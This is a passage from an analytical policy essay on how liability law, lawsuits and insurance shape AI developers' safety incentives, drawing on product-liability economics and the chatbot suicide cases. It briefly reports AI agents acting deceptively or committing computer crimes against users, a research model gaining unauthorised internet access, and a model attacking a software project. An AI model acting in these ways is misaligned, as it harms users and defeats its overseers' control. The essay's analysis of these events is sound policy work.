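There is less evidence that companies responded by abandoning automated decisions. The Bamberg court's order covered one person's score. SCHUFA went on scoring almost the entire adult population, and its redesigned system is as automated as the old one.

The strongest example of withdrawal comes from the Netherlands, where the data-protection authority fined the credit agency Experian 2.7 million euros in 2025. Loschelder (2025), a German law firm, compares this fine to the one in Hamburg. Experian had stopped supplying credit reports on people in the Netherlands at the start of that year and agreed to delete its database. But the authority objected mainly to how Experian had collected personal data and failed to inform people about it. The case shows that a supplier facing enforcement may leave the market, though it provides little evidence on whether duties on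 lenders would make them stop using scoring models.

Article 22 may become less strict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. A lender would then have less reason to employ a reviewer in name only, because it could more easily justify a fully automated refusal. The borrower would still be entitled to human intervention on request. The lender could have its clerks focus on contested refusals, but it would have less legal reason to check the rest.

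## What producers did when courts made them pay

Companies could often satisfy the GDPR by writing better letters, but compensating injured people costs much more. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and vaccines have faced that cost for decades. Economists have studied how they responded, mostly by counting patents and products, because safety is harder to measure. Lawsuits over chatbots are newer, and no court has yet ordered damages in the best-known cases, but chatbot companies have already changed their products several times.

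### Five cents' worth of polymer

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of polymer from DuPont, a large chemical company. Surgeons later noticed that the implants were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could still pay.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. At five cents a joint, DuPont would have had to sell material for 800 million joints to take in that much.

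DuPont stopped supplying makers of all kinds of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992, during a similar wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

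To measure the effect on research, Galasso and Luo compared two groups of American patents from 1985 to 1995. One group came from categories in which at least 80 per cent of patents concerned implants, and the other from the remaining categories of medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged research. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. The decline occurred among both small and large companies, and for both important and minor inventions.

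The economists found no significant drop in the number of implant operations, which makes a loss of public confidence a less likely explanation for the fall in implant patenting. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. The loss of suppliers was therefore probably an important cause. The suppliers' own research hardly suffered. Their patenting on the affected polymers did not measurably decline, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of the business.

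A simple model explains why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the material costs nothing to make, and implant makers value a unit at anything from zero to $1, spread evenly. If each unit exposes the supplier to expected liability costs of l, a supplier charging p earns

(p − l)(1 − p).

The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, where l is its liability cost per sale. Without liability, it charges 50 cents and half of the implant makers buy. If l is 60 cents, it charges 80 cents and only a fifth of them buy. Once l reaches $1, nobody will pay enough to make a sale worthwhile, and the supplier leaves the market. Real suppliers had even less room to adjust, because they sold the same materials to many industries through wholesalers and could not easily charge implant makers more.

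The supplier in this economic model cannot make its material safer, so liability can only raise the price or end the sale. An AI developer can often make its system safer. Suppose a developer expects to pay $3 million a year for harm its system causes in hospitals, and a $1.5 million safety programme would cut that to $0.5 million. If hospitals pay the developer $5 million a year, it should run the programme, because its profit would rise from $2 million to $3 million. If they pay only $1 million, it would lose money with or without the programme, so it should stop selling to hospitals. Liability can therefore lead a developer to invest in safety for its main markets and abandon its small ones.

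In August 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for implants from liability. The exemption does not apply if the supplier took part in designing, testing or producing the implant, or if the material itself was defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss the case early, which matters because DuPont's losses came from defending lawsuits that it won. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, since implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering them better indemnities.

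The study estimates that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure does not fully account for injuries those devices might have caused, and the study does not show whether the implants that did reach patients became safer.

Strict operator liability would resemble the 1998 act if victims could claim only from the operator. Fear of lawsuits would then give a developer no reason to stop supplying hospitals. But if victims could still sue the developer, it could end up in DuPont's position when an operator became insolvent.

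### Liability and research spending

The implant makers faced an unusually large and sudden threat. Under more ordinary conditions, liability may encourage research. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring their exposure by what they spent on liability insurance. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, for example from 4 per cent of sales to 4.6 per cent. The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs and negative at very high ones.

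The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on how to make them, as one would expect if companies were trying to design safer products. However, Viscusi and Moore compared different companies during the same period. Companies that do a lot of research may also sell newer and riskier products, which would raise their insurance costs even if liability had no effect on research.

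Another result bears more directly on operator liability, because a doctor who uses a medical device is in much the same position as an operator who uses an AI model. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo looked at American states that had limited doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, and found that medical device patenting fell significantly on average after the reforms. Their explanation is that doctors who face more liability want devices that reduce injuries, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent them.

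This result is some of the best evidence that a user's liability can influence its supplier's research. It supports the economic argument for making operators pay, although malpractice law, unlike strict liability, generally requires fault. The result may not carry over to AI, because doctors can see how patients fare and learn from published trials of a device, whereas a lender using AI rarely learns which of its refusals were wrong.

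A drug company or an AI developer may also charge the same price everywhere, even when only one state changes its law. Helland and colleagues argued in 2018 that making the producer more liable in a small state can then increase sales of a harmful product there. Suppose one American state moved liability for wrongful loan refusals from lenders to AI developers. If a developer kept a single national price, lenders in that state would no longer pay damages, and the model would cost them almost nothing extra. They might then use the model more and check it less.

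Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that leading medical device companies introduced fewer new products in categories where lawsuits had occurred, even when they had not been sued themselves. They did not introduce fewer products in other categories, and they did not patent less. They seem to have kept inventing but become more cautious about selling. Similar caution could lead an AI developer to delay a dangerous model, but it could equally delay a safer replacement for a model already in use.

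### Small aircraft and childhood vaccines

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 freed makers of small aircraft from most liability once a plane was 18 years old. Cessna had stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986, blaming the cost of liability, and resumed production after the law passed. This suggests that liability had reduced supply, though demand for small planes had also been weak.

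Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared aircraft on either side of the 18-year limit before and after the law. They found that the end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident. Owners retired older planes, flew less at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. They apparently took more care because they knew they could no longer recover money from the manufacturer.

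This matches De Chiara and colleagues' prediction that users check less when the producer pays. But it cannot show whether liability makes producers design safer products, because the manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier. The evidence supports Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability more than it supports a claim that manufacturers' incentives never matter.

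Vaccine makers faced many lawsuits in the early 1980s, mostly over the whooping cough vaccine. Some left the market, and the price of the remaining vaccine rose steeply. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited the companies' liability and set up a no-fault compensation fund, which now collects a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The tax does not depend on how many injuries a vaccine causes, so it gives manufacturers no incentive to make safer vaccines.

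Research on vaccines nevertheless increased. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by Finkelstein of three policies that raised the use or profitability of existing vaccines, including the 1986 scheme. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines, but this figure combines all three, so it does not isolate the effect of limiting liability.

In the 1990s American doctors began using a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, which Japan had adopted in 1981. Earlier lawsuits may have encouraged this change, but it came after the limit on manufacturers' liability and needed a regulator's approval. Vaccine makers can thus improve safety without paying most injured people directly, but they work under a system of clinical trials and approval that has no equivalent for AI models in the United States.

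### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people create and talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user in Florida, killed himself in 2024. In October of that year, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The founders had previously worked at Google, which later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

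eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reported that on the day of the lawsuit, the company introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reported that it also announced better detection of unsuitable content and a message directing users to a suicide-prevention line if they mentioned suicide or self-harm. The company must have started this work before Garcia filed. It may have been responding to her legal threat, to the death itself, or to journalists' questions.

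By the end of 2024, Character.AI faced a second lawsuit and had developed a separate model for teenagers. OODA Loop described the model as more conservative, especially about romance, with stricter blocking of users' prompts and the model's replies.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She allowed the product liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because it had allegedly taken a substantial part in building its models into the service. The 1998 implant law similarly distinguishes suppliers that merely sell a material from those that help design the finished product.

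Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. It also introduced age checks. Garcia's case had not reached trial.

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026), so it is unclear whether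 Google paid anything or whether the settlement required further changes to the product.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August that year for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they are right, OpenAI first protected itself against a kind of harm that was already likely to get it sued and that it had promised to indemnify business customers for.

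OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day it was sued. It said it would improve how ChatGPT blocked dangerous content and make it easier for users to reach emergency services. In September it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their accounts to their children's and restrict how their children use ChatGPT.

In October OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to retrain its default model. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts found that the new model gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

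The lawsuits now joined with the Raines' case concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several of the plaintiffs. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued. Users complained, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, explaining that very few people still chose it. The lawsuits may have made the second removal easier, but the first happened without them, and OpenAI reversed it under commercial pressure.

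Courts have moved slowly. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still appointing lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By then OpenAI had released several new models.

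One court acted faster by ordering a specific restriction. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. Within about a week a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order applied only to his account and did not require OpenAI to change the model.

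Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the October complaints. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and safeguards that users can easily get around. They also point to agents that act deceptively or commit computer crimes against their users' intentions. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

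These claims are closer to alignment than the earlier cases about individual deaths. A developer could respond by doing the safety research it had promised or, more cheaply, by promising less, since the states mainly complain about misleading statements. The outcome may therefore depend on whether courts award money for past statements or require changes to the models and how the developer tests them.

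### Retraining or restricting access

The two companies changed their models' behaviour, added filters and limited who could use the services.

| Date | Company | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Suicide-prevention message and stricter detection of unsuitable content | Filter |
| Late 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers, with more blocking | Model and filters |
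| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | Access |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Default model retrained on conversations about distress | Training |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for users under 18 | Access |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Principles for teenage users | Rules for model behaviour |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT | Withdrawal |

OpenAI's retraining is the clearest case of alignment investment. Character.AI's model for teenagers is harder to classify. In guidelines quoted by ConductAtlas, the company says that this model has "additional and more conservative classifiers" than the one for adults. Classifiers are programs that sort text into categories, which lets the service block some of it. The company does not say in the guidelines how much the underlying model differs.

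A filter can prevent many injuries cheaply, and a good one is better than an unsuccessful attempt at retraining. But it doesn't change the model's tendencies, and it may miss dangerous replies that contain none of the expected signs. An age limit doesn't protect adults. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations with vulnerable people, a fifth of them with minors, and one in 100,000 leads to serious harm. A perfectly enforced age limit would prevent the 20 serious harms to minors, out of 100 in total. Retraining that halved the risk for everyone would prevent 50, but a company sued mostly by parents might still prefer the age limit.

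Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, called Character.AI's age limit a "good first step" but said technology companies tend to make minimal changes after harm has happened, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Jain's organisation is suing the industry, so the criticism is unsurprising. Still, ending a central feature for a whole age group is a substantial restriction, and it probably cost the company more than the filters it added a year earlier.

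None of these changes involved interpretability research or work on the hidden misbehaviour that AISI found in its tests. The lawsuits were about failures in conversations that families could read afterwards, and companies responded to those failures much as they would to any risk customers could observe.

### When Tesla and Air Canada had to pay

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was reaching for a dropped phone when his car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial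 judge refused to overturn the verdict.

By dividing the fault, the jury reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two thirds, but it also awarded punitive damages more than four times as large as what remained. A developer facing such a jury would have a strong reason to avoid conduct that looks reckless, but a weaker reason to prevent accidents that the jury would blame mostly on the user.

In December 2023, more than four years after the crash, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States following an investigation by the federal road safety regulator. The recall was a software update to Autopilot that added more warnings and checks on drivers' attention. It came before the verdict, so the verdict cannot have caused it, although the lawsuit was already under way.

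Tesla made both the car and its driving software, so the verdict applied directly to the developer. The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is closer to operator liability. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the reduction after his journey. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund him.

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Under strict liability, the airline would also have had to pay.

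The decision did not discuss any supplier of the chatbot, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the system worked. Nothing public indicates that a supplier shared the cost or changed its technology because of the case. It was hardly worth pursuing a supplier for 812 dollars. If 10,000 passengers had received the same wrong answer and each been owed that amount, the airline would have lost 8.12 million dollars and might well have demanded a refund, an indemnity or a better chatbot. It might also have replaced the chatbot with a page stating the correct policy, which would have solved the problem without any investment in AI.

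### Publicity, regulators and voluntary pauses

Character.AI's age limit had several possible causes. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions pressure from lawmakers as well as lawsuits. The company cited regulators' questions and news reports, according to The Record. Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating seven companies over chatbots' effects on children. Senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the same week Character.AI announced the limit, and California had just passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

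These pressures arose partly from the same deaths, so their effects are hard to separate. The lawsuits also added to the publicity. Garcia's and the Raines' complaints gave reporters and legislators detailed accounts of what the chatbots had told users, much of which would otherwise have stayed private. A lawsuit can therefore lead a company to change its product even without a verdict, by informing customers and regulators.

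This indirect effect would be weaker under strict operator liability if most claimants dealt only with the operator. If a lender quietly paid each refused borrower 3,000 euros, the public would have little reason to ask who had trained the model. In the Garcia and Raine cases, the company named in the headlines could change the product.

Developers have also paused or delayed work when no damages award required it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the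 delay.

These pauses are closer to what advocates of strict developer liability want than age limits or suicide-prevention messages are. They also affected models that had not yet reached customers, who could hardly have demanded a discount for risks they did not know about. OpenAI already faced dozens of lawsuits when it paused, so liability may have made it more cautious. But it said it paused because containment had failed during its own research, and the operators who use its models had not paid anyone for that failure.

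## Harms too large to pay for, and what insurers do

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If a model causes $200 billion of damage and its developer has $5 billion, the victims bear at least $195 billion under any liability rule, unless someone else pays. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an operator owes more than it has. Insurance can cover part of the shortfall, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to check how safe a model is.

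### When bankruptcy is the worst outcome

Economists call a party judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, so he takes too little care and may take up a dangerous activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

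Shavell proves that a strictly liable party with very few assets takes no care, and that its care then rises with its wealth. A poor party behaves the same way under negligence, but it starts taking proper care at a lower level of wealth than it would under strict liability, because proper care frees it from liability instead of only making an accident less likely.

Ramakrishnan applies this to a developer that has $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety regimes. In the table, the developer's cost is what it spends on safety plus the expected loss of its $5 billion. Society's cost includes all the expected harm.

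| Safety regime | Spending on safety | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to a strictly liable developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would leave society about $1.6 billion better off. Moving from basic to advanced would cost the developer another $40 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million.

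Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer has a chance of owing nothing, and even a small increase in that chance is valuable to a company facing ruin. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing may save the firm. Under strict liability they couldn't make that argument, and the decision would fall more to managers and programmers, who may worry less about legal risk.

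On his own figures, though, a negligence rule would lead the developer to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one. If courts required the advanced regime, the developer would comply, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the $60 million cost of the basic regime. If courts required the comprehensive regime, complying would cost $200 million. The developer would do better to choose the basic regime, accept that a court would find it careless, and risk bankruptcy, so the model would be more dangerous than if courts had required only the advanced regime.

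The choice also depends on how the developer expects courts to rule. If courts would certainly find the basic regime careless, the advanced one must give the developer more than a 60 per cent chance of escaping liability after a catastrophe to be worth choosing.

Greater wealth strengthens a developer's incentive to invest in alignment under both rules. A strictly liable developer would choose the advanced regime once it had more than $8 billion, and the comprehensive one once it had more than $37.5 billion. A negligence rule requiring the comprehensive regime would lead a developer to adopt it from $30 billion, so negligence is better at securing that regime only in the fairly narrow range between $30 billion and $37.5 billion.

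MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell treats care as effort, not money. When care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. A company close to bankruptcy gives up little by spending on safety, since the money would otherwise go to its creditors and victims. The effect is small for rare disasters. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive regime has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in bankruptcy, so the effect reduces its $200 million price by only $0.2 million.

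It is unclear how many AI developers are judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because much of their value lay in software, reputation and staff, which creditors cannot easily sell. They might have had to ask investors for more money just after a disaster.

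Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, which contradicts both Trout's earlier work and Weil's. But the conclusion depends on the size of the damages. A $20 billion test is suitable for assessing what insurance could fix, but the harm in Ramakrishnan's example is ten times as large. The company figures also date from the first half of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were growing very fast.

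### Operators who cannot pay

Under strict operator liability, this problem arises much sooner because many operators are small. In the earlier example, a $15 million safety programme would have halved the $1 million of harm that each of the fifty operators expected to pay for, so it was worth $25 million to them together.

Now suppose that 30 of the 50 operators can pay only a fifth of the damages they would owe. The programme saves each of them $0.1 million instead of $0.5 million, so it is worth $3 million to those 30 and $10 million to the other 20, or $13 million in total. The developer cannot recover the programme's $15 million cost, so it drops the programme, even though it would still prevent $25 million of harm.

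Hay and Spier propose making the developer cover whatever its customers cannot pay. The missing $12 million in savings would then go to the developer, and it would run the programme. This remedy fails when the developer cannot pay either.

Operators that cannot pay also have an advantage over competitors. A solvent lender expects to pay $1 million in damages and a judgment-proof one only $0.2 million, so the judgment-proof lender can charge borrowers less. Over time the rule could move business towards the lenders with the least reason to buy a safer model.

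### Charging for a disaster in advance

No court can collect $200 billion from a bankrupt developer after a catastrophe. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

Suppose a flaw in a model creates a 0.1 per cent chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, and the developer has $5 billion. The developer would be unable to pay $195 billion of the damages, so the expected uncompensated harm is $195 million. The same flaw is likely to cause ten smaller incidents, perhaps intrusions into computer systems, each costing $2 million. A court could add $19.5 million in punitive damages to each of the ten awards. The flaw's expected cost to the developer would then rise from $25 million to $220 million, and a $100 million repair would become worthwhile.

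American law would have to change considerably before courts could base punitive damages on harm that has not happened. Weil knows of no precedent for this, and courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary carelessness. He thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation than from the courts.

A more serious objection is that the developer might remove the warning signs without reducing the danger. A $5 million filter might stop nine of the ten small intrusions but do nothing to prevent the catastrophe. With the filter, the developer would expect to pay $31.5 million in total, far less than the $100 million repair. It would therefore install the filter, leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged and giving outsiders fewer signs of it.

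Weil accepts that this could happen. He would make the punitive award depend on whether the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. A court that knew about the filter would award little or nothing extra, since the filter is the most cost-effective way to prevent intrusions and does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. That would remove both the reward for hiding the problem and the reason to repair it. The method works best when a developer can prevent the small incidents only by fixing the underlying flaw, and a court would need good alignment research to know whether that was the case.

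Some warnings also injure nobody. Claude Mythos 5's failed attack on a software project clearly showed a dangerous tendency, but without an injury nobody would have damages to claim, so a court would have no award to increase. Weil concedes that his approach works poorly if developers expect few smaller incidents before a catastrophe.

### How an insurer could reward safety

An insurance premium also makes a company pay for a disaster before it happens. But a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem known as moral hazard.

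In Shavell's model, if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and prices the policy accordingly, a fully insured customer takes the right amount of care, because each precaution lowers the premium by the harm it is expected to prevent. If the insurer cannot observe care, customers buy only partial cover and generally do not take the right amount of care.

People who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause may not buy liability insurance. If a man with $30,000 insured himself against a $100,000 claim, 70% of his premium would cover losses that his victim would otherwise bear. Shavell finds that he may sensibly decline the insurance, even if he dislikes risk.

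Insurers can influence their customers in several ways. An insurer could offer a developer a lower premium for more thorough testing, or make regular audits a condition of cover. It could exclude a risky use, such as letting an agent trade without supervision, until the developer showed the use was safe. It could also make the developer pay the first part of every loss, or refuse to pay if the developer had broken the policy's conditions.

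Some insurers have gone further. American car insurers set up a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the power plants it covers and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Trout also cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer when monitored.

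But an insurer can also save money by preventing successful lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits. An AI insurer could similarly advise a developer to keep fewer records of its safety tests.

For this reason Trout thinks insurance works better with strict liability, the opposite of Ramakrishnan's conclusion about companies near insolvency. Under negligence, an insurer that covered every developer would want all of them to meet the industry's usual standard, but it might not want to fund research that raised the standard and made its other customers look careless. Under strict liability, the insurer would gain from any reduction in harm. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for a developer with little insurance,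 and Trout's is stronger for one whose insurer would cover much of the damages.

The effect of insurance on the developer's incentive depends on how far premiums reflect an operator's choice of model. Suppose the 30 poorer operators must buy full insurance. If their insurers pass on all the savings from a safer model, the programme is again worth $25 million and the developer runs it. If the insurers charge the same premium whichever model an operator uses, the 30 operators save nothing by choosing the safer one. The programme is then worth only the $10 million that the other 20 would save, compared with $13 million without insurance. If all 50 operators had full insurance, the programme would go ahead only if insurers passed on at least 60 per cent of the savings.

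### Texas oil producers

Oil and gas companies in Texas provide some of the best evidence on compulsory insurance. A company that drills a well must eventually plug it, or the well may pollute the groundwater. Small companies could avoid this expense by going bankrupt. A 2001 law required producers to buy a bond, a form of private insurance, to cover damage beyond what they could pay. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers based premiums on a company's finances and safety record.

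Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the rule's effects. From March 2002, each company became subject to the rule when it renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the rule from those of changes in the oil price.

| Measure | Before the requirement | After it |
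|---|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in a year | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Smallest fifth of companies leaving | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of companies leaving | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Unplugged wells left behind by departing companies, per month | About 16 | About 3 |

The figures come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. The wave of departures lasted about a year, and only 5.5 per cent of companies left the following year. Rule violations fell by about 23 per cent. Among the smallest 80 per cent of companies, output fell by about 5 per cent when the requirement took effect for them, compared with about 1 per cent at licence renewals in the surrounding years.

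This is strong evidence that judgment-proof companies behave differently and that compulsory insurance can reduce harm, but weaker evidence that insurance makes companies more careful. Many small producers cut output, and those with the worst records left the industry, so production moved to larger companies that already followed the rules. The largest companies' violations hardly changed.

A similar requirement for AI might drive out thinly funded operators and leave the market to banks and hospitals that can pay for mistakes. This would help indirectly with the problem of the fifty operators, since solvent customers will pay more for a safer model. But the smallest fifth of the Texas companies each earned less than about $27,000 a year, so they are a poor guide to a frontier developer. The insurers judged the companies that ran the wells, and the study does not measure whether makers of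 drilling equipment improved their products.

Later research suggests how companies might get around such rules. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American oil and gas companies often sell wells that bring in little money, particularly to companies with lower revenue. The wells produce about as much after the sale, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Some sales may move wells to companies that can run them more cheaply, but others may let a rich company pass the cleanup to a buyer that can leave it undone.

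Under strict operator liability, a bank could try to limit its liability by having a small subsidiary or an outside firm make its automated loan decisions. If that firm counted as the operator, borrowers would have a claim against a company with almost no assets. A legislature could prevent this by treating the bank as an operator too, or by requiring the firm to carry insurance.

### What AI policies cover

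At the end of 2025, few insurance policies mentioned AI. According to Trout, three ordinary kinds of business insurance might pay for harm that a model causes. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers failures such as faulty advice or broken code. General liability insurance covers injury and property damage, for example when a model controls a machine. Some cyber policies might cover a security hole that a model created.

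Brokers expected these policies to cover most of the losses that AI had caused so far, including those from hallucinations and copyright claims. Insurers could dispute this where a policy didn't mention AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. The industry calls this unplanned exposure "silent AI", after a similar problem with cyberattacks in the 2010s.

Insurers had begun to respond with exclusions. Trout cites a November 2025 report that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was adding exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Trout thought insurers might then sell AI cover separately. These exclusions may have spread considerably since.

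An exclusion alone gives a developer little reason to improve its model. A lender whose policy stops covering generative AI bears its own losses. It may then demand a safer product, but only if it can pay those losses and can tell which product is safer. A separate AI policy could do more if its price depended on the model.

Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limited what the insurer would pay for a single error, however many people it harmed. With a limit of $5 million per error, an insurer would pay at most $5 million in total for fifty lawsuits over one security failure. The lender that wrongly refused 2,000 borrowers could face the same limit, because its insurer might treat all the refusals as one error in the scoring model.

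The largest developers may not need an outside insurer. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft own captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can satisfy an insurance requirement cheaply, but it has little independence and is unlikely to stop its parent from releasing a risky model.

### Examining the model or the paperwork

Under operator liability, insurers would directly influence alignment only if they examined the model as well as the operator's procedures. They are unlikely to do this for small customers, given the usual economics of insurance.

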